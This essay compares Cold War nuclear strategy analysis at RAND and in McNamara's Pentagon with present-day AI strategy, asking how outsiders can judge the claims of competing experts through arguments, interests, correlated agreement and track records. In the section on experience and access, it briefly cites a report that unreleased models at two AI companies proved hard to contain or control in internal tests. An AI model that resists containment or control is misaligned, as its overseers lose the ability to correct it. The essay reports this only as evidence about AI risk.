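RAND's best-known analysis began in the summer of 1951 with questions from Air Force headquarters staff. Basing bombers close to their targets had an obvious advantage, because shorter flights need less fuel and fewer tanker aircraft. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, and three colleagues studied what else depended on a base's location.

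In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) measured how far each base was from the targets, from good places to enter Soviet air defences, from its own supplies, and from the places from which an enemy could attack it. They then estimated how these distances jointly affected costs, losses to enemy fighters and losses on the ground. A base near the Soviet Union was close to the targets but also close to the places from which it could be attacked.

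The Air Force planned to move many of its bombers to overseas bases in wartime, where a surprise attack could destroy much of the force before it took off. Keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them in the air would have been safer, but the same budget would have bought far fewer of them. Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred to keep them in the United States and have them land overseas only briefly to refuel.

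A made-up example shows why the distances have to be considered together. Suppose a fixed budget buys 1,000 bombers at overseas bases, 900 that refuel on the ground overseas, or 500 that refuel in the air. If a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of the first force, 20 percent of the second and 10 percent of the third, then 200, 720 and 450 bombers would survive. The second plan leaves the most bombers, even though the first is cheaper per bomber and the third would lose a smaller share of its force.

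RAND finished this phase of the work in 1953 and briefed it widely in the Air Force, which adopted much of the recommendation. Officers could check the distances, the cost of tankers and the likely warning time without a war, but they couldn't check what the Soviet Union would do, and no attack ever tested the estimated losses.

Early in 1954, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman) warned that the defences planned for the bombers would be useless against an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which would arrive with almost no warning, and that the Soviet Union might be able to build one by about 1960. The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in 1957. Wohlstetter and Hoffman saw the technical danger early, though nobody can score a forecast that something "may be feasible".

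This work helped establish the idea of a secure second-strike force, one that could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. In an American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven said that Air Force leaders wanted the B-70, a bomber that would fly higher and faster than earlier ones, because their careers had taught them to value height and speed. He said the civilians objected, on the basis of this idea, that missiles could destroy the bombers on their small number of airfields, and preferred missiles in submarines or scattered concrete silos.

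Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and an attacker needs two to destroy one in its silo. An attacker who fired all 1,000 would destroy 500 and have none left, while the other side would still have 500. But if the other side instead had 1,000 bombers on 40 airfields, the attacker could destroy nearly all of them with 40 accurate missiles. Anyone can follow this argument, so a president could accept it without deferring to Enthoven.

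### Counting missiles and soldiers

In the late 1950s many Americans, including many analysts at RAND, believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in ICBMs, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. According to a secret estimate in December 1957, the Soviet programme had extremely high priority, and officials argued about that judgement for years. CIA (1975) attributed the dispute to a huge "information gap", which satellite photographs, intercepted communications and spies closed in late 1961.

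The intelligence agencies then cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. They now believed that most of the Soviet ability to attack the United States lay in bombers and submarines, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The ICBMs threatened some American cities but were only a limited threat to nuclear forces based in the United States. So the surprise missile attack that worried Wohlstetter was further off than many at RAND had thought.

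Well-informed people argued for four years about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Photographs then settled the question within months. The error also came partly from misjudging what the Soviet Union would choose to do. It could build ICBMs, as Wohlstetter and Hoffman had expected, but it chose not to build many of its first model.

Enthoven's office did better with the Soviet army. American planners believed that it could field about 175 divisions, while the American army had 16. Enthoven told WGBH in 1986 that this made no sense, because the Soviet army had about two million men and the American army had about one million. That is roughly 11,000 men per Soviet division and 62,000 per American one, so planners who treated the divisions as equal greatly exaggerated Soviet strength. When Enthoven's analysts counted soldiers and weapons instead, they found that the two alliances had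 about the same number of soldiers in central Europe.

The analysts had intelligence data, and other people could repeat their count. Although Enthoven was describing his own success, and equal numbers don't mean equal fighting ability, the count did correct a belief that experienced officers had held for years.

When the analysts didn't have enough data, they sometimes recommended insurance. McNamara approved an extra missile factory in case the Soviet force turned out much larger than predicted, though he expected never to use it. The factory cost far less than building the missiles straight away, and people could see its value without being sure about Soviet plans.

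### Whether a nuclear war would stay limited

The analysts also advised on questions they could not answer with photographs, such as whether a country attacked with a few nuclear weapons would stop fighting, reply with a few of its own, or fire everything it had.

In the summer of 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening West Berlin, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote a paper on the crisis for Kennedy. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) describes his advice as the selective use of nuclear weapons to raise the risk of total war until the Soviets backed down. Enthoven's office developed a doctrine of "controlled response" for fighting a nuclear war in stages. Kahn drew up a 44-rung escalation ladder.

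Enthoven later defended controlled response by arguing that every president since Kennedy had supported some version of it. Their support shows that the doctrine was persuasive, but none of them had fought a nuclear war, so they couldn't confirm that it would work. Arms Control Wonk (2009) called the Cold War writing on escalation deeply flawed because it assumed rational choices, which might be rare once nuclear weapons had gone off. In a secret 1983 war game called Proud Prophet, senior Pentagon officials found it very hard to stop a conflict from escalating. This is some evidence against the doctrine, though players may act differently when they know that nobody will die.

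Judgements about limited nuclear war failed Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since nobody had practised with real outcomes. They may have failed the first as well, because nobody knows whether there are reliable signs that an enemy is about to stop.

Wilson thinks governments should have listened more to officers, who had at least fought large wars. A 1948 war plan called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on about 70 Soviet cities, and its planners expected the Soviet Union to invade Europe anyway. They were experienced and their forecast was sober, but like Kahn's escalation ladder, it has never been tested.

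After 80 years, experts still disagree about why Japan surrendered in 1945, so even the one war in which a country used nuclear weapons has not settled what they achieve. Wilson argues that Japan surrendered because the Soviet Union declared war on it, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had little effect. Japan's Supreme Council did not meet about Hiroshima in the two days after the news came, but it was discussing surrender within hours of learning that Soviet troops had attacked. Other historians give the bomb much more weight.

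### What the advisers did not know in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and prepared to invade. Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Katzenstein reports that Schelling felt exuberant during the crisis because he expected, based on his theory, that Khrushchev was about to suffer a humiliating defeat. He couldn't understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious. Judged only by the outcome, Schelling did quite well. There was no war, and the Soviet missiles left Cuba, though Kennedy conceded more than the public knew.

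Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, McNamara learned that there had been 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, not the 10,000 the Americans had thought. American analysts had spotted short-range Luna missiles during the crisis, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, policymakers found out only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for them had already reached the island. By Katzenstein's account, the local Soviet commander controlled these weapons for several days. An American invasion force might well have faced a nuclear attack.

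McNamara told the conference that an invasion would have led to nuclear war with 99 percent probability. He had no good basis for such an exact figure, but the discovery was a strong reason to think an invasion would have been far more dangerous than its planners had believed. Even after the crisis, when Kennedy ended the blockade in November, he did not know that nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons were still in Cuba, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

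Other dangers came from people far below the two leaders. The US Navy dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* says that two of its senior officers wanted to fire the torpedo and a third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In Minnesota, a guard at an air base mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong bell then rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots who thought war had begun headed for the runway until an officer drove out to stop them.

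Schelling knew accidents could happen and wrote about threats that "leave something to chance". But he expected leaders to grow more careful as they came closer to war. Kennedy and Khrushchev did, which supports him, but their caution would not have helped if the officers on the submarine had fired.

### Rigour and luck

Some scholars still regard the Cuban missile crisis as a success for careful reasoning. Katzenstein cites the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, who admire the open discussion among Kennedy's advisers and how Kennedy made the final decision. Katzenstein replies that Kennedy hid some of his dealings from those advisers, who never agreed among themselves. The United States also had 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so under a simple theory of deterrence, Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles.

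Other scholars think luck mattered much more than the strategists admitted. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that people are too confident that leaders can manage nuclear crises, and that researchers should study luck seriously. Some participants also credited luck. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy, called the result "plain dumb luck", and *Luck in war* (Hatfield, 2013) quotes McNamara as saying "we lucked out".

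Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) go further and reject the idea that only experts in deterrence theory can have an informed opinion. They argue that most of the theory is speculation about how one country would respond to another, and that anyone can join in. This is too harsh on the work about bases and silos, which contained real calculations, but it is a fair criticism of confident claims that a nuclear war would stay limited.

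But luck is also hard to measure. When a false alarm ends harmlessly, the world may have nearly ended, or any one of several safeguards may have been enough to prevent a war. Survival doesn't show which is true because, as with the 1997 forecasts, decades without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk was low.

The case for secure second-strike forces gets stronger if luck matters a lot. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet computers to report five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm, though he later put his confidence at about 50–50. A government whose weapons can survive an attack can wait to see whether such a warning is true. So the analysts probably made the world safer with this idea, even if they were wrong to think leaders could control a crisis.

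### Experience, method and a single history

The nuclear case offers little evidence that years of experience improve strategic judgement. Enthoven was new to military affairs when he challenged officers who had spent their careers working with bombers. He had a method, access to secret data, and a question he could break into measurable parts. Expertise also helped most with measurable things in the forecasts of nuclear proliferation, where engineering limits what a country can do.

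The officers disagreed. A letter in American Heritage's *Military Vs. Civilian* complained that the Whiz Kids began with widespread military support and then took over the work of generals and admirals. Some of that work needed knowledge civilians lacked, and being right about divisions did not prove they were right about how to fight in Vietnam. McNamara later thought that President Johnson's team had failed to see the Vietnam War as the enemy saw it.

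We can't know from one case how things would have gone without the civilians. The generals might have built a vulnerable bomber force and blundered into war, or the Navy might have put missiles in submarines anyway, and little would have changed. The peace since 1945 is also a single outcome, and many policies and luck may have combined to produce it.

The comparison with Singularity strategy is imperfect too. Nuclear strategists could study weapons that engineers had already tested, and the opponents they tried to predict were human. In 2012 Singularity strategists had no comparable AI to examine. They can now test AI systems for particular abilities and dangers, and the nuclear example is most encouraging for this part of their work. When they predict how governments would behave in a race to build superintelligence, they are closer to Schelling in 1962, who did not know about the warheads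 when he concluded from his theory that the crisis would end well.

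## How an outsider can judge a claim of superior understanding

President Kennedy could check for himself the argument that missiles in silos would survive an attack better than bombers on airfields. He couldn't check Schelling's belief that a few nuclear strikes would make the Soviet Union back down, so he had to decide how far to trust Schelling. People who listen to AI strategists often face the same decision, and the strategists contradict one another.

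Plato had Socrates ask whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a harder case, in which two people who both claim to be experts disagree and a novice knows too little about the subject to decide between them. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a novice's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought that novices can sometimes find good reasons to prefer one expert to another, though often they can't.

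Goldman's two meanings of "expert" roughly match the earlier distinction between knowledge and accuracy. In the weak sense, experts know the evidence, the arguments and what the leading people think of them. In the strong sense, they also know the true answers to the main questions in their field. Outsiders can't tell from how knowledgeably a strategist discusses the literature whether the strategist is an expert in the strong sense.

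### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, other people's assessments of them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman expected novices to have trouble judging experts' arguments, because these rely on many statements a novice can't verify. Singularity strategy is easier to check than particle physics, because many of its steps concern companies, governments or simple arithmetic. An intelligent outsider can check some of these steps without trusting anyone.

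For the other steps, the outsider can watch a debate. If one strategist answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some sign that the first knows more. But Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice in debating. A strategist who has heard the same objection fifty times will answer it quickly, whether or not the answer is good.

Credentials are worth less in Singularity strategy than in medicine. Goldman argues that novices can verify that some experts get results, and can then reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend. Nobody has verified that any Singularity strategist gets results, so novices have no proven expert to start from. A job at a well-known institute shows that insiders think highly of someone, but the experts Burgman and McBride studied were poor at predicting which of their peers would do well.

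An outsider can more easily discover an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Part of this gap may exist because the companies chose to fund studies of more promising drugs, but it is large enough to be a good reason to check who funded a study.

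AI company staff gain if their company keeps building, and many safety organisations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous. This makes it hard to dismiss one side for its interests without also dismissing the other. An outsider can learn more from people who speak against their own interest, such as a company employee who says the company should stop training more powerful models.

### Twenty strategists who agree

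Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement gives an outsider no further evidence for the guru's claims, no matter how many followers there are or how often the guru is right.

The reason comes from probability theory. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim H. Their shared belief multiplies the odds that H is true by

When two people, X and Y, both believe a claim H, the strength of their agreement as evidence for H is the product of two ratios. The first is the probability that X believes H if H is true, divided by the probability that X believes it if H is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H. In symbols, this is [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)].

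The first ratio measures how much more likely X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second measures the same for Y, given that X already believes the claim. A blind follower always agrees with X, whether or not the claim is true, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is still 1 if Y agrees with X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong (0.8/0.8).

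Suppose X is twice as likely to call a plan dangerous when it is as when it isn't. If an outsider thought danger and safety equally likely, X's warning raises the probability of danger to 67 percent. If Y would agree 90 percent of the time when X is right but only 60 percent of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another 1.5, raising the probability to 75 percent. So Y's agreement counts to the extent that Y might have caught X's mistake, by studying the matter separately or by testing X's reasons against objections X had not considered. An outsider can ask a strategist who agrees with a famous colleague what would have made them disagree.

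Many strategists give numbers, such as the year in which they expect AI to surpass people, and an outsider may want to average them. Suppose that each strategist's error has variance *s*² (the average squared size of the error, if the errors centre on zero) and that any two strategists' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of *N* errors is *N* variances of *s*² plus *N*(*N* − 1) shared terms of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

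*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

If the estimates of 20 strategists have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a variance of 0.62*s*². The average of *n* independent estimates would have a variance of *s*²/*n*, so these 20 strategists count as 1/0.62, or about 1.6, independent ones. Even a million strategists with the same correlation would count as fewer than 1.7, so the average of two equally accurate, independent estimates would have a lower variance than the average of all million.

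Nobody has measured this correlation for strategists, and 0.6 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.2, the 20 strategists would count as about four independent ones. But strategists read many of the same essays and often work at the same few institutes, so an outsider who has already heard five of them will probably learn more from a historian of arms treaties than from a sixth strategist.

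### What a good record is worth

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 only someone with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. Outsiders can check strategists' predictions about AI in the same way, once the dates have passed.

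How much an outsider learns from a strategist's predictions depends on how many there are. Suppose an outsider thinks a strategist has a 20 percent chance of being skilled, where a skilled person gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and an unskilled person gets 50 percent. The strategist then gets eight out of ten right. A skilled person is (0.7⁸ × 0.3²)/0.5¹⁰, or about 5.3, times as likely to produce this record as an unskilled one. This raises the odds that the strategist is skilled from 0.25 to 1.33, or a probability of 57 percent.

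The table gives the results for other records. The last column shows how often at least one of 20 unskilled people would do as well or better.

| Correct out of 10 | Odds multiplied by | Chance the strategist is skilled | Chance that one of 20 unskilled people does as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2.3 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 57% | 67.5% |
| 9 | 12.4 | 76% | 19% |
| 10 | 28.9 | 88% | 2% |

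Even after eight correct answers, the outsider should expect the strategist to get the next question right only about 61 percent of the time (0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.5). An outsider who has studied the question carefully might do as well.

The last column matters when somebody cites one impressive record as proof that a field contains real skill. A group of 20 unskilled people would produce at least one record of eight or better about two-thirds of the time. If each member instead had a 20 percent chance of being skilled, the group would do so about 92 percent of the time. Learning that such a record exists therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second group by less than 1.4.

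The 57 percent figure still holds for the individual if 20 percent was a fair starting estimate for everyone in the group and the ten predictions are the whole record. The second condition often fails. An unskilled person who makes 30 such predictions will get about 15 right, and an admirer can easily select ten that include eight correct ones. Outsiders should ask for the complete list, or choose the questions themselves before the answers are known.

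The predictions should also be about different things. If all ten depend on whether AI progresses faster than most people expect, they may amount to a single prediction. Getting one prediction right multiplies the odds of skill by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, which raises the probability of skill from 20 to 26 percent.

A few specific predictions can be better evidence of skill than many yes-or-no answers. Goldman's example is landing a spaceship on the moon, where so many sequences of steps are possible that a guess would almost certainly fail. If a skilled strategist has a 30 percent chance of picking the right answer from 100 equally plausible ones, and an unskilled person has a 1 percent chance, one success multiplies by 30 the odds that the person is skilled. This only works if the person stated the answer precisely.

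All this measures skill only on the kind of question the strategist answered. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) argues that an expert's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded their belief about that question is, and that general expertise doesn't guarantee a well-founded belief.

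### Fields where only the skilled can recognise skill

Track records help only if outsiders can tell success from failure. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if they can and "subtle" if they can't. Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car, but few people can tell a good proof in number theory from nonsense.

Outsiders can still trust some subtle fields because of their links to obvious ones. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a "cognitive island", where people need skill of their own to recognise it in others. He thinks morality and art are the most likely examples. High finance before the mortgage crash had some links to obvious fields, but it was so hard for outsiders to check that for a time it was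 almost as bad as an island. Nguyen calls such a field a "cognitive swamp".

Outsiders would probably struggle to judge expertise in Singularity strategy. Predictions about AI progress are fairly easy to check, since companies release the systems and other people test them. Claims about which plan is best are harder to check, and accurate predictions are only weak evidence for them, because someone can forecast the technology well and still recommend a bad plan.

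A complete novice on an island has no way to find a good adviser, but someone with a little skill does. Nguyen describes an adviser who keeps raising arguments that, after some thought, you recognize as better than your own. You then have reason to think the adviser is more skilled than you. An outsider who has spent a month reading about strategy could use this test. Passing it is better evidence that the adviser knows the arguments than that the adviser weighs them well, and a gifted persuader might also pass.

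People risk choosing advisers by the same judgement that they want the advisers to correct. Someone with bad moral judgement will pick bad moral advisers, find that the advisers agree with them, and grow more confident. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber", and it can trap even diligent, honest people. In AI, a reader who already expects disaster may find the most alarmed strategists the most thoughtful, while a reader who expects slow change may find the sceptics more sensible, so the two can end up further apart after a year of reading.

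The two readers would also struggle to agree on who should judge between them. Nguyen points out that libertarians and progressives may accept the same people as economists, but each side will trust a different group of them most.

One proposed solution is for outsiders to let everybody influence them instead of choosing advisers. The philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models, and it worked only when people's confidence was a good sign that they were right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Since confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, outsiders would do better to press strategists for checkable predictions.

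### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

An outsider who finds a strategist more reliable than themselves still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that they should set it aside. Adapting an idea that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed for political authority, she holds that an authority's belief replaces your other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. In her view, you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working it out yourself.

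Raz argued that if an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, you return to your own higher error rate whenever you overrule it. Zagzebski also uses experiments in which a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one flashes the rest of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right only about 62 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

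Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this view. She thinks experts are advisers, like expert witnesses whose testimony jurors weigh with everything else they have heard. If your own reasons no longer counted, you could hardly notice that an authority had told you something absurd, or choose between two authorities who disagreed. Lackey also points out that you could follow a reliable authority every time without discarding your reasons, by giving the authority's opinion enough weight that it always outweighs them.

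Your own opinion is useful even when a strategist is right more often than you are. Suppose the strategist is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, you are right on 60 percent, and the two of you make mistakes independently. When you disagree, the odds that the strategist is right are (0.8 × 0.4) to (0.2 × 0.6), a probability of 73 percent, so it still makes sense to follow the strategist. When you agree, the probability that you are both right is 86 percent. If you ignored your own opinion, you would be 80 percent sure in both cases and wouldn't know when to be more careful.

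Zagzebski's view has defenders. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends it, or a view much like it, against Lackey's criticisms. *Preemptive Authority* argues that laypeople shouldn't reject an expert judgement merely because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. It also argues that laypeople who accept Zagzebski's view can still reject some of the outrageous judgements that are false. The first point matters for AI, because the idea that AI could kill everyone once sounded outrageous to most people, and the heads of three leading AI companies have since signed a statement about that danger. But a person who weighs testimony can also take an outrageous claim seriously if the evidence for it is good enough.

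No strategist has a record of picking the best plan, so an outsider currently has little basis for the judgement that Zagzebski requires on that question. She also allows you to justify an authority by judging that believing them will give you beliefs more likely to survive your own careful reflection. Lackey objects that members of a cult could easily pass this test. Singularity strategists and their followers could too, since a belief about the Singularity may survive years of reflection just because nothing has happened to contradict it.

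Replacing your own reasons with an authority's judgement is also a problem if you later stop trusting the authority, because you may have ignored the evidence you would need to start again. Anyone who had relied on MIRI's judgement instead of their own would have faced this problem when MIRI changed its plan.

Lackey thinks outsiders can judge an adviser partly by how well the adviser explains things and answers questions. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, but knows this only because a competent colleague said so and gave no details. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist can't answer any questions about it, so Lackey thinks the specialist is unfit to announce it as an expert. An outsider can likewise ask a strategist why they put the risk from AI at 30 percent. If the answer is that a respected colleague gives that figure, the outsider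 has learned only the colleague's opinion.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also criticises Zagzebski, and favours an authority who helps people put their own reasons in order and understand the question. This is a good standard for a teacher, but less useful for choosing between two strategists who both explain themselves well.

### Research success and other signs of skill

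In 2025 Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, argued that success in technical research is only weak evidence of good strategic judgement. Many people nevertheless trust a strategist because of that success. People at Nanda's talks kept asking broad questions, such as whether research like his would really help make AI safe, and then took the answers too seriously.

Nanda's main reason was the lack of feedback on strategy. Experiments on neural networks often show researchers that they are wrong, and some people who do very well under those conditions form poor views about strategy that nothing ever corrects. Strategy also requires knowledge of politics, economics and what companies would be willing to do, and nobody chose these researchers for that knowledge. Nanda added that people's opinions often reflect whom they talk to most. Saying this went against Nanda's interest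 as a prominent researcher, which makes it a little more credible.

One person who works on AI policy replied that research with slower feedback, such as work on how AI affects society, may train strategic judgement better than experiments on neural networks do. That is possible, but slow feedback could equally leave more mistakes uncorrected.

Nanda admitted to having no great answer to the question of how to recognise good strategists. The discussion produced several suggestions.

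The most obvious way to judge such a claim was to look at predictions. Nanda gave the most credit for nontrivial predictions and for positions that Nanda, who knew the field well, had once found ridiculous but that turned out to be right. The policy worker thought forecasting success was an acceptable test but recognized that the most important questions take too long to resolve.

The policy worker also valued people who had noticed a gap in AI safety or governance years before others did. Nanda considered this an especially important part of a forecasting record. But an outsider needs to know about every warning such a person gave, because someone who gave two important warnings early may also have given 18 that were wrong or irrelevant.

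Another suggestion was to look at influence on policy, such as holding a senior government job or helping to write export rules for computer chips. Nanda objected that many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways. The policy worker replied that strategic skill matters more for a politician's adviser than for a politician. But influence mainly shows that an adviser persuaded someone powerful. Schelling wrote for a president, but his theory of limited nuclear war was no easier to check as a result.

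Another reply proposed asking researchers whether they try hard to have good strategic views, since many will openly say that they don't. The question is easy to ask, but the answer is useful only if it is no, because the outsider can then stop giving weight to that researcher's casual remarks about the future. If the answer is yes, the outsider learns only that the researcher has made an effort, as have all the strategists in this debate.

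Nanda advised learning many people's views well enough to argue for each of them, and then forming an overall picture. This keeps an outsider from depending on one person. It doesn't solve the problem of strategists learning their views from one another, unless the outsider also finds out where each view came from.

### Written arguments and broken proofs

An outsider who can't judge a strategist's argument can ask other people to judge it, but only if the strategist has written it down. This is the main objection to deferring to arguments that circulate only among insiders, as many of MIRI's did in 2013.

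Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography shows how much checking an argument may need. Researchers have good reason to attack a published security proof, because finding a mistake earns them recognition, yet some proofs were used for years before anyone found that they relied on a false assumption. For example, a proof might assume that the attacker sees only the encrypted messages. If the computer takes slightly longer to reject some messages than others, the attacker may be able to work out the contents from the delays, even though every line of the proof is valid.

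Someone defending MIRI's old plan for a small, secret team replied to Wei Dai that experts can build systems that are probably secure against certain kinds of attack, and can know that they have done so. That is true, but the experts learned which assumptions to distrust partly by watching other people break published systems.

If each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing a particular mistake, three insiders would all miss it 34 percent of the time, while 20 independent reviewers would all miss it less than 0.1 percent of the time. The real benefit of adding reviewers is smaller, because some mistakes lie in assumptions that all the reviewers share. Reviewers from different fields are less likely to share assumptions.

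A strategist may still have good judgement that they can't put into words. Nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies couldn't at first explain how they did it, but blood tests could show whether they were right. Outsiders have reason to trust a judgement that nobody can explain if it comes with a good record. When there is no record, a written argument that has survived hostile review is also a reason for trust. A strategist who offers neither is asking to be trusted only because of their experience.

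### Experience and access

Some people deserve a hearing because of what they have seen, even if they are new to strategy. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. An engineer who joined one of the companies six months ago may know more about those tests than an outside strategist with twenty years of experience.

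Goldman compared judging an expert with judging an eyewitness. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was there and has good eyesight. Outsiders can similarly ask laboratory staff which model they saw, how long ago, and whether they ran the tests or heard about them from a colleague. The date matters because someone who left a company a year ago has not seen its latest models. Outsiders can also ask whether several people saw the same thing separately, or whether an outside organisation has repeated the tests.

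The staff have seen evidence mostly about what AI can do now. According to Axios, some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others say that training should stop. They work at the same two companies, so access alone has not led them to agree on what to do. Access can settle narrower questions quickly, as satellite photographs did when Americans were arguing about how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

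Access can distort judgement too. Someone replying to Nanda pointed out that prominent researchers hear confidential information and talk with important people, which generally improves their views, but that people also try harder to persuade them. Companies also decide what their staff may see and say. An outsider who can't inspect the evidence should treat "I have seen the tests" as testimony about the tests, and ask for a separate argument if the speaker then recommends a plan.

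### One claim, step by step

Moss, a hypothetical strategist with fifteen years in the field, asks a foundation to pay for a campaign to get governments to replace competing AI projects with a single international laboratory. She says the campaign has about an 80 percent chance of making the world safer. An official at the foundation could decide how much to trust her as follows.

1. Split the claim into parts. The campaign works only if governments agree to the laboratory and the laboratory is then more careful than the companies would have been. Moss gives each part 90 percent, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 81 percent, so her figures are consistent.
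2. Judge the arguments that need no trust. Moss has published her case that a single laboratory would be under less pressure to hurry, and critics have found only small faults in it. The official gives that part 80 percent. Moss has written nothing about why governments would agree, and says that years of talking to diplomats have convinced her. After reading about earlier treaties, the official gives that part 40 percent. The official's own estimate for the campaign is therefore 32 percent.
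3. Match the record to the parts. Moss has a complete list of ten old predictions, and eight were right. All ten were about what AI would be able to do, so they say almost nothing about whether governments will agree.
4. Ask what Moss has seen. She recently tested an unreleased model and found it hard to control. This is a good reason to think the danger is real, but it doesn't make an agreement more likely.
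5. Trace the supporters and the interests. Twenty other strategists back the plan, but most of them learned it from Moss, so the official counts them as one or two. Her institute also hopes to advise the new laboratory.
6. Defer on each part separately. The official moves three-tenths of the way towards Moss on how careful the laboratory would be, from 80 to 83 percent, and one-tenth of the way on whether governments would agree, from 40 to 45 percent. The new estimate is 0.83 × 0.45, or about 37 percent.
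7. See whether the decision depends on the weights. These weights are the official's own judgement, and no formula supplies them. If the official doubles both, the estimate rises only to 43 percent, still far below Moss's 81.

The official turns down the full campaign but offers to pay for a first round of talks if Moss writes down how many governments will join within eighteen months. She predicts at least six. After that period, the official will have one result on the part of Moss's claim that nobody had been able to check.
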